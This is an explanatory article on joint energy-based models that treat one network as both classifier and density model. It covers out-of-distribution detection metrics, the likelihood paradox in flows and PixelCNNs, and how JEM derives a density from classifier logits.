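# Joint energy-based models: one network as classifier and density model, and its use in detecting unfamiliar inputs

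## Classifiers, densities and how the detection of unfamiliar inputs is measured

A joint energy-based model (JEM) is a neural network that works both as a classifier and as a probability density over its inputs. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name and the construction. One proposed use is detecting unfamiliar inputs, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. An ordinary classifier labels such an input as it would any other. A network that has also learned the distribution of its training data should give the input a low density, which can serve as a warning. Nearly all of the evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from small photographs and a few summary measures.

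### What a classifier computes

A classifier for K classes takes an input x and outputs K real numbers, one per class. These are the logits; write f(x)[y] for the logit of class y. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)[y'])}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1. These add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Logits of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The overall level of the logits therefore doesn't affect the label, and a JEM uses that level to represent the input's density.

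Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average cross-entropy over the training set. For a single input x, the cross-entropy is −log p(y|x), where y is the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is. Because the average includes only training examples, it does not specify what the network should output for other kinds of images.

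The probabilities also have to add up to one over the K listed classes, and the list has no entry for "none of these". *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) attributes this problem to the closed-set assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A network could in principle indicate uncertainty by giving every class the same probability, but the exponential in softmax grows so fast that small gaps between logits become large gaps between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, its highest class probability averaged 91%. For a classifier of everyday objects, the average was 77% on noise and 72% on photographs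 of scenes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded from the same experiments that the highest label probability can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. It is a poor measure of confidence by itself, but it tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and a detector needs only that comparison. This probability, here called the confidence score, has been the baseline for detection ever since. It requires nothing beyond the classifier, so a density is worth the extra training only if it detects unfamiliar inputs better.

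### Densities and energies

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. A probability density p(x) assigns each point a non-negative value. Its integral over a region is the probability that an image from the modelled source falls there, and its integral over the whole space is one. Unlike p(y|x), which gives the probability of each label for one image, p(x) can be used to compare different images. Almost all points in the space look like static, so a good density over photographs would place nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the space.

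Keeping the total at one is the awkward requirement, and energy-based models get round it by putting it off. Start from any function E(x) that returns a single number, the energy, and define

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(-E(x))\,dx$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the partition function, Z, makes the values integrate to one. Any energy function therefore gives a density, provided Z is finite, and lower energy means higher density. Song and Kingma (2021) explain in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* that the modeller can choose the function freely, but training is harder because Z is unknown.

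Z is unknown because computing it exactly requires the energy of every possible image, and with 256 brightness levels for each of 3,072 numbers there are about 10^7398 of them. Averaging over a random sample of images does not help much, because the sample would consist of static and miss the tiny region where a good model puts its probability.

For ranking inputs, none of this matters. Take logarithms and log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, where log Z is the same number for every input to a given network. Subtract the values for two images a and b and it cancels:

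$$\log p(a) - \log p(b) = E(b) - E(a)$$

If a has energy −12 and b has energy −7, the density at a is e^5, or about 148, times the density at b, whatever the value of Z. A detector that only has to determine which of two images is less likely can therefore compare their energies directly. Z cancels only when both energies come from the same trained network. Different networks have different values of Z, so comparing their raw energies does not show which one gives an image the higher density. Each training step also changes Z along with the weights, so the training procedure has to account for it. Some models whose densities can be computed exactly still rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones, so having a density does not guarantee a correct ranking.

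Without Z, researchers also cannot report the probability that a density model assigns to held-out data, which is the usual measure of such a model. Grathwohl and colleagues instead used measures of the quality of the model's generated images. The most common is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It is the distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to the features that a pretrained Inception network extracts from real images and the other to those it extracts from generated images. A lower FID is better, but a good FID is evidence only about the generated images and doesn't show how the same network ranks an image that it did not generate.

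### From a score to a measure

A detector combines a score s(x), which is higher for inputs that look familiar, with a threshold that separates accepted inputs from rejected ones. The score can be the highest label probability or log p(x) without its constant. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, defined their detector this way, accepting an image when its score exceeds a threshold δ. Where to put the threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and Salehi and colleagues treat that choice as a separate difficulty. Comparisons between scores therefore use measures that either avoid the threshold or fix it by a rule.

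AUROC measures detection without relying on a single threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold is lowered from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC is also the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. For example, if three familiar inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and two unfamiliar inputs score 5 and 1, there are six pairs to compare. The 9 and the 7 are higher than both unfamiliar scores, while the 4 is higher than the 1 but lower than the 5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones.

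FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts. With only three familiar inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold has to be at 4 or just below. The detector then accepts the unfamiliar input that scores 5 and rejects the one that scores 1, so the FPR95 is 50%. A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95 because a few low-scoring familiar inputs are enough to lower the threshold. For example, Liang and colleagues tested the confidence score of a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object against crops from photographs of other things. Its AUROC was 0.953, but its FPR95 was 34.7%.

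Papers differ on which group counts as positive, and this changes what "false positive" means. Liang and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive, as in the definition above. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, count unfamiliar inputs as positive. Under their convention, the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, and the false positives are familiar inputs wrongly rejected. In the toy example, the threshold would move above 5, the detector would reject the familiar input that scored 4, and the false positive rate would be 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

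The choice of measure can also decide which detector looks better. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists results from the OpenOOD framework for many scores on the same classifiers. The confidence score has an average AUROC of 0.898 and a false positive rate of 37.2%. The energy score, computed from an ordinary classifier's logits with a LogSumExp formula, has 0.900 and 48.2%. The two scores are nearly equal on AUROC, but the older and simpler confidence score has a false positive rate 11 percentage points lower.

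The third common measure is AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. With familiar inputs as the positive group, recall is the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar. Unlike AUROC, precision depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the test set. At a threshold of 4, the toy detector accepts the inputs that score 9, 7, 5 and 4. Three of these are familiar, so precision is 0.75. Adding a second copy of each unfamiliar input leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the share of pairs ranked correctly stays the same, but it lowers precision at that threshold to 0.6.

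A detector with no skill has an AUC-PR about equal to the share of positives in the test. With familiar images as positives, this baseline is 0.28 for ten thousand familiar images against 26,032 house numbers, and 0.64 for the same ten thousand against 5,640 textures. The result also depends on which group is treated as positive. For one detector on one pair of datasets, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 0.89 with familiar images as positives and 0.97 with unfamiliar ones. An AUC-PR is nearly uninterpretable without the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and the choice of positive group, which is a good reason to prefer AUROC when comparing papers.

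### The standard test

The familiar data are usually CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The network trains on 50,000 of them, and the other 10,000 serve as familiar inputs at test time. The unfamiliar inputs come from other collections, which the network has not seen:

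- SVHN consists of house-number digits that Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, cropped from Street View photographs. TensorFlow's catalogue gives 26,032 test images, at the same 32 by 32 size.
- CIFAR-100 has the format of CIFAR-10 but a hundred other classes, among them leopard, bus, bottles and pickup truck.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.
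- Textures holds close-ups of surfaces and patterns, 5,640 images of 47 kinds by the count in *OpenCIL* (2024).
- Noise is synthetic. Liang and colleagues drew every colour value independently, either uniformly between 0 and 1 or from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and unit variance, clipped to that range.

Grathwohl and colleagues used the first three in their detection tests. The setting is old and the images are tiny, but researchers still use it. Park and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 results in June 2026, alongside tests on larger images.

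These collections differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. Neighbouring pixels are unrelated in noise but mostly match in any photograph, so a crude measure of local smoothness would separate the two without using what the photograph shows. CIFAR-100 can't be separated from CIFAR-10 this way, because both are subsets of one larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and their images have the same size and look and usually show one object. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, calls a change "near" if only the content differs and "far" if the image style also differs obviously. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applied FID to the datasets themselves and found CIFAR-100 closer to the CIFAR-10 training images than SVHN is.

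Even strong recent detectors have this difficulty. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detector reaches a perfect AUROC of 1 when the unfamiliar images are handwritten digits, but 0.918 when they come from CIFAR-100. The difference between near and far sets can be much smaller. For the plain confidence score, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.880 on near sets and 0.907 on far ones, so a detector that fails on CIFAR-100 may also have trouble with far sets such as house numbers and textures.

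Part of the difficulty comes from the labels. Krizhevsky's class definitions for CIFAR-10 restrict "truck" to big trucks, put SUVs under "automobile", and leave pickup trucks out of both. A pickup from CIFAR-100 therefore counts as unfamiliar to a network trained on thousands of CIFAR-10 cars and big trucks. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reversed the test, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, and examined the CIFAR-10 images that its detector most readily accepted. These included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Fox and kangaroo are both CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right to accept the images, but they counted as errors in the benchmark. For density models, it is also not obvious that a smooth density fitted to 50,000 small photographs should be low on a pickup, because the pickup is unfamiliar only by the list of classes, and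 p(x) alone does not include that list.

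## Density models that rated unfamiliar images as likely (2016 to 2021)

In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs by fitting a density model to a network's training inputs and distrusting the network wherever the density is low. For years, this method could not be used on photographs because no density model fitted them well enough. By 2018, several kinds of network fitted photographs well enough for researchers to test whether unfamiliar ones receive low densities.

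### House numbers above the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, ran that check on three kinds of model. PixelCNN is autoregressive: it predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together. A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each image by a hidden code and yields only an approximate density. Glow is a normalizing flow. It turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x) with an invertible function f, and training shapes f so that z resembles a draw from a standard Gaussian. The log density is then exact:

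$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant in the last term measures how much f stretches the space around x.

Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images, 3.464 on held-out CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on the house numbers of SVHN. The gap of 1.075 between the last two adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 dimensions. Going by the average log densities, the model therefore gave a house number about 2^3300 times the density of a held-out CIFAR-10 image.

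The inversion appeared with several pairs of datasets. Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Trained on celebrity faces, it gave higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN. Trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, it rated SVHN much higher than ImageNet and both CIFAR sets modestly higher. PixelCNN and the VAE showed the same inversion when trained on FashionMNIST and tested on digits, and when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. A Glow model trained on SVHN, however, correctly gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 images.

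Nalisnick and colleagues then ruled out some easy explanations. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have removed it. Averaging five independently trained models barely changed it. A version of Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image had the same problem, so that term's much larger values for house numbers could not explain the gap.

Their own account uses the spread of pixel values. Suppose two sources of images, the training source p* and another source q, have the same average image x₀. A second-order expansion around x₀ gives

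$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

where Σ is each source's covariance. In the constant-stretching version of Glow the relevant curvature is negative whatever the weights, so the source with less variance gets the higher density. Summed over pixel positions, the variances of SVHN in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it, with a similar mean and a smaller spread. This also explains why the inversion runs in only one direction, and it makes a prediction that they confirmed: pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's density. A plain grey image did best of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The derivation is a local approximation, which they call crude, and it covers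 only one restricted type of flow. It doesn't explain why PixelCNN behaves the same way.

Researchers now call this result the likelihood paradox, as in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), and work on it continues in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026). Reversing the score would flag the house numbers as unfamiliar, but it would also accept random noise, which these models correctly rate as least likely.

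### High density is not where samples fall

One proposed cause would apply even to a flawless model. In a standard Gaussian of 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but sampling will never produce that point. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average one, so its distance is close to √3072, or about 55. Nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58, in a thin shell called the typical set. The density at the origin is e^1536 times the density at distance 55, but the volume available at distance r grows as r^3071, and out to about 55 the volume grows faster than the density falls.

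Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that images of house numbers are a similar case. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives them high density, yet its samples never look like house numbers. A detector should therefore reject inputs whose density is either too high or too low. Their test averages −log p(x) over a batch of M images and compares the result with the average over the training set. If the difference exceeds a threshold set on held-out familiar data, the test rejects the batch. An energy model could use the same test, because the unknown log Z cancels here too.

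With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. Glow trained on faces was a worse case, because its densities for faces and for both CIFAR sets peaked at nearly the same value. No threshold on density, one-sided or two-sided, can separate groups that overlap like that. Testing batches is also easier than the usual task, since a detector usually has to judge one input at a time and unfamiliar inputs rarely arrive together. Grathwohl and colleagues later applied typicality to single inputs through a gradient-based score called approximate mass.

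### Simple images, backgrounds and neighbouring pixels

The sets that outrank CIFAR-10 contain visibly simpler images. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) computed densities for twelve datasets under Glow and PixelCNN++, a refined PixelCNN, both trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest densities, followed by handwritten characters and digits on black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. They then averaged noise images over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels, gradually turning the static into a uniform colour, and the density rose at every step.

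They measured simplicity by compressing each image losslessly and counting the bits. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log density was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. Compressed size alone detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.077, compared with 0.083 for Glow's density. Ranking images by their compressed size in a general-purpose file format therefore reproduced nearly all of a trained density model's ranking, including its mistakes.

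An identity from information theory makes this less strange. For images from any source q,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how badly p fits q and is large when q is unfamiliar. The entropy H(q) measures how varied the images of q are and does not depend on the model. A source of simple images can have so little entropy that its average log density is high despite a poor fit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, also note that the inversion appears particularly when the new data are simpler than the training set.

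Serrà and colleagues corrected for an image's simplicity by subtracting its compressed size from −log₂ p(x), with both in bits per dimension. Higher scores indicate more unfamiliar inputs. Because a compressor implicitly assigns probabilities to all images, the score is the log of the ratio between the probabilities given by a general model and by one specialised in CIFAR-10. With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100 it raised the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.736, but this overstates how well the method detects unfamiliar images, because the familiar group consisted of training images. The same score separated these from held-out CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.618, so part of the CIFAR-100 result only reflects whether the model had trained on an image. With PixelCNN++, the corrected score reached only 0.535 on CIFAR-100. Glow's results on SVHN ranged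 from 0.787 to 0.974 depending on the compressor.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave a more specific version of the same explanation in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found that the density a PixelCNN gives to pictures of clothing or digits depends mostly on the number of black background pixels. They trained a second model on randomly perturbed images, so that it learned the background but little of the content, and divided the first model's density by the second's. With this ratio, the AUROC for distinguishing clothing from digits rose from 0.091 to 0.996. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes a drawback of the method, which is that the user must work out what counts as background in the data and train a model of it.

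Neither correction explains why a network with millions of weights tracks such crude properties. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a mechanism inside the flows. A typical layer splits the pixels into two sets, like the white and black squares of a chessboard. A small network uses the "white" pixels to predict a shift and a scale for the "black" ones. Larger scales increase the stretching term and so the density, but they also magnify any prediction error and push z away from the centre of the Gaussian. The layer therefore raises the density most when it can predict each pixel accurately from its neighbours. It can do this in nearly any photograph, and even more easily in an image with large flat areas. Networks trained only on images of clothing also filled in handwritten digits accurately.

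They also proved that the training objective does not determine how much density a model assigns to unfamiliar images. Given any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, one can keep the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and move the rest of the probability into tiny balls around the unfamiliar ones. The new density has the same value at every training image, and so the same training loss, but it can be arbitrarily high on the unfamiliar images. The density a trained model assigns to those images therefore depends on its architecture and on how training proceeds.

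Changing the architecture helped a little. With a bottleneck that stopped the layers from copying neighbouring pixels, flows assigned higher likelihoods to clothing than to digits, but still assigned slightly higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. Training on features instead of raw pixels helped more. Flows trained on raw CIFAR-10 pixels had AUROCs of about 0.06 on SVHN, while a flow trained on features from an EfficientNet, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, reached 0.73. A flow trained on face features separated faces from house numbers almost perfectly. Much of this improvement probably came from the labels used to learn those features. Researchers later tested whether energy models also rely on low-level features.

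In later results, detection often got worse as the density model fit better, which suggests that poor fit alone does not explain the failures to detect unfamiliar images. In *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained flows matched or, in most cases, beat fully trained ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) deliberately distorted the covariance of a mixture of Gaussians fitted to a classifier's features, and detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

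### A perfect density and a change of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, asked what would happen if the fit were perfect. Their argument starts from a requirement. Suppose someone re-encodes every image by an invertible function f, losing no information. An ideal classifier would give each image the same label as before, and an ideal detector should likewise give the same verdict, since the object in the photograph hasn't changed. Densities do change:

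$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Where f spreads points apart the density falls, and where f squeezes them together it rises.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. If x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, the density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1. If we record z = x² instead, we divide the density by the slope of this function, 2x, and get a density of 1 everywhere. If we record z = x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 50 where x = 0.1 and 0.62 where x = 0.9. The ranking of the two points has reversed, even though the observations are the same and all the densities are exact.

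The flattening works in any number of dimensions. It replaces an image's first value with its rank among all images, its second value with its rank among images that share the first value, and so on to the last. The result is uniform over a cube, so the density score is the same for every image and a typicality test accepts everything. Le Lan and Dinh also show that for almost any chosen score, a re-encoding that changes just one coordinate can make the density equal to that score. Requiring a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, a local twist of space can move a familiar and an unfamiliar point to each other's places, swapping their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

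Another example uses pixel colours. Nearly all pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person picks out the white pixels as odd. But the white pixels fall in a colour range one thousandth the size of the black range, so their density equals that of the black pixels. Only the dark grey pixels have a lower density.

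These existence proofs show that the success of density as a score depends on the coordinates as well as on the distribution. They do not show that density must fail in any given set of coordinates. The ratio of two densities stays the same when the coordinates change, because both densities change by the same factor and it cancels. This puts the corrections for backgrounds and complexity on firmer ground than the raw density, although someone has to choose the second density and thereby guess what unfamiliar inputs look like. Label probabilities also stay the same, because p(y|x) is p(x, y) divided by p(x), so a joint model's confidence score does not depend on the coordinates, while its density score does.

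The argument also assumes that the true density is positive everywhere. If house numbers had a density of exactly zero under the true distribution of CIFAR-10, no smooth re-encoding could raise it, and the fitted model would be at fault. Le Lan and Dinh mention concurrent work that takes this view. They reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Stored images are also discrete, and re-encoding does not change the probability of a discrete image, although that probability depends on how finely the format divides up colours.

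Le Lan and Dinh respond to the objection that nobody uses such contrived encodings, and that a method that works on pixels, whose values correspond to brightness, needs no guarantee for other encodings. They concede that people rarely design input features to mislead a density. But they argue that cameras, processing and downsampling all shape pixel values for other purposes, and that distance between pixel values is a poor guide to difference in meaning.

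The objection has some force against the twists and swaps, but natural coordinates are not unique. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, and physical light intensity, which is an equally reasonable scale, is roughly the stored value to the power 2.2. Switching from stored values to intensities raises an image's log density by 1.2 bits per dimension relative to an image with stored values twice as large. That is more than the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the Glow experiment. Moreover, the house numbers in SVHN received the higher densities when pixels were the coordinates. For density to work as a score for unfamiliarity, the coordinates would have to reflect what the user means by unfamiliar, and nothing about pixels ensures that.

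### Why energy models looked like a way out

An energy-based model also defines a density, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem list it with flows and VAEs among the models trained by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it. Arguments about typical sets, entropy and coordinates therefore apply to it as much as to Glow. Researchers hoped that its training would make it behave better in practice.

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained a convolutional network that outputs a single energy for each image; later papers call the model IGEBM. Each training step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of negative samples, which are images that the model itself produces. To make one, the procedure starts from an image x and repeats

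$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \nabla_x E(x) + \omega$$

where α is the step size and ω is a little Gaussian noise. This is Langevin dynamics, and for CIFAR-10 they used 60 steps. In 95% of cases the chain starts from an earlier sample kept in a replay buffer of 10,000 images, and otherwise from uniform noise. They also limited how steeply the energy can change from one image to the next, and penalised energies of large magnitude to keep the values from drifting.

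Energy models are appealing for detecting unfamiliar images because they train on their own samples as well as real images, while flows and PixelCNNs train only on real images. If an energy model gives low energy to images unlike the data and a sampling chain finds them, the next update raises that energy. Du and Mordatch compared the three types of model on CIFAR-10, scoring images by log density and measuring detection by AUROC.

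| Unfamiliar images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | Energy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Single-colour images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| Uniform noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The energy model does clearly better than the other two on the sets where they do worst. Its average of 0.62 overstates its performance because it includes noise, which all three models detect perfectly. Without noise, it averages 0.53, barely better than guessing. It still tends to rate textures and single-colour images as more likely than familiar ones, which suggests that its bias towards simple images is weaker but not absent. Baselines also vary between papers. Serrà and colleagues measured 0.083 on SVHN for both PixelCNN++ and Glow, far below the figures here.

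Du and Mordatch offer two explanations for the lead. One is that negative sampling removes spurious regions of low energy. The other is that the energy network avoids constraints that its rivals face. It can process the whole image at once, whereas PixelCNN++ has to process an image in sequence, which makes overall coherence hard to assess. A flow has to transform one connected distribution into the data distribution, so if the data form separate clusters, some density remains between them.

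Du and Mordatch did not test either explanation separately, and there are reasons to doubt the first. Sampling can only correct regions that the chains reach. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to give faces low density, it learned to do so but still gave house numbers about the same density as CIFAR-10 images. Du and Mordatch also report that long sampling runs drift towards oversaturated images, so the model still does not assign its lowest energies to its most realistic images. It is also unclear whether the energy model detects unfamiliar images better because it fits the data better. Du and Mordatch tried for over two days to estimate its likelihood on CIFAR-10 and stopped with a very large gap between the lower and upper bounds.

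In the same paper, Du and Mordatch also used energies to classify images. They took a class-conditional version of the network, which gives an image a different energy for each of the ten classes, and picked the class with the lowest energy. This was right 49.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and well over 90% for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. The detection results came from another network, trained without labels, so the paper did not show a single energy model both classifying images and detecting unfamiliar ones.

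## How one network is made both classifier and density model (2019)

Du and Mordatch built an energy model and found that it classified poorly. In December 2019, Grathwohl and colleagues started instead from a network that classifies well. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) has the same outputs as an ordinary classifier and needs no extra layers, because it computes the density from the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the softmax probabilities.

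### From logits to a density

The construction gives a density to every pair of an image x and a label y:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{Z}$$

The energy of a pair is therefore minus its logit. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, write out the constant:

$$Z = \sum_{y} \int \exp(f(x)[y])\,dx$$

It covers all classes and all possible images, so every pair shares the same Z. The density of an image by itself is the sum over its possible labels:

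$$p(x) = \sum_{y} p(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{y} \exp(f(x)[y])}{Z}$$

Matching this with the general form exp(−E(x))/Z gives the energy of the image:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{y} \exp(f(x)[y]) = -\mathrm{LSE}(f(x))$$

LSE is short for LogSumExp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. Dividing the joint density by the image's density gives the label probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)} = \frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)[y'])}$$

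This is the ordinary softmax. Z cancels, so the network's label predictions are the same with or without the new interpretation.

Z must be finite. It is finite for images, because pixel values have a fixed range and any continuous network gives a finite Z on a bounded set of inputs. Over unbounded inputs, Z would usually be infinite, because a typical network's logits keep growing in some directions.

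A classifier with two classes might output the logits 2 and 0 for one image. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the label probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the LSE is log 8.39, or 2.13. If it outputs 12 and 10 for another image, the label probabilities are the same, but the LSE is 12.13. An ordinary classifier treats the two images identically, whereas JEM assigns the second e^10, or about 22,000, times the density of the first.

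Taking logarithms of the softmax formula shows how a logit splits into two parts:

$$f(x)[y] = \log p(y \mid x) + \mathrm{LSE}(f(x))$$

For the first image, the logit of 2 is the sum of the class's log-probability, −0.13, and the image's unnormalized log-density, 2.13. The logit of 0 is likewise −2.13 plus 2.13. Ten logits therefore give nine independent numbers about the label and one about the density.

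The LSE lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. An image therefore has a high density whenever at least one logit is high, even if the label is unclear. If an image has ten logits of 5, each class has a probability of 0.1 and the LSE is 7.3. If a second image has one logit of 5 and nine very low ones, its label is nearly certain and the LSE is about 5. A detector based on label probability would rate the second image as more familiar, while one based on density would rate the first as more familiar.

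These formulas apply to any classifier, but ordinary training gives no reason to expect a good density. Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each class's logit is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if the class is correct. With logits of 2 and 0 and the first class correct, the gradients are −0.12 and 0.12. The gradients always add up to zero, so the label term raises the correct logit as much as it lowers the others in total. The overall level of an image's logits can still drift during training because all images share the same weights, but the loss does not tie that level to how common similar images are. JEM adds a generative term to the loss to make this connection.

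### The gradient of the density

Raising log p(x) on the training images requires the gradient of log Z as well as that of the energy. The gradient of log Z turns out to be an average, where θ stands for the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\int \exp(-E(x'))\,\bigl(-\nabla_\theta E(x')\bigr)\,dx' = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E(x')\bigr]$$

The factor exp(−E(x′))/Z inside the integral is the model's own density, which turns the integral into an expectation over images drawn from the model. Substituting this into the gradient of log p(x) gives

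$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = -\nabla_\theta E(x) + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E(x')\bigr]$$

This is why Du and Mordatch use a training rule that lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the model's samples. The rule requires those samples but not the value of Z.

Suppose only three images are possible, A, B and C, with energies of 1, 2 and 0. Their probabilities under the model are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the training image is A, raising log p(A) means lowering A's energy with a strength of 0.76 and raising the energies of B and C with strengths of 0.09 and 0.67. C gets a larger upward push than B because the model gives it the highest probability, although it is not in the data. Once the model's samples have the same distribution as the data, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average.

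In a JEM the energy comes from the logits, and the chain rule shows how each push spreads over the classes:

$$\nabla_\theta E(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta f(x)[y]$$

Each logit moves in proportion to its label probability. If a sample from the model has a frog probability of 0.9, raising its energy mostly lowers its frog logit.

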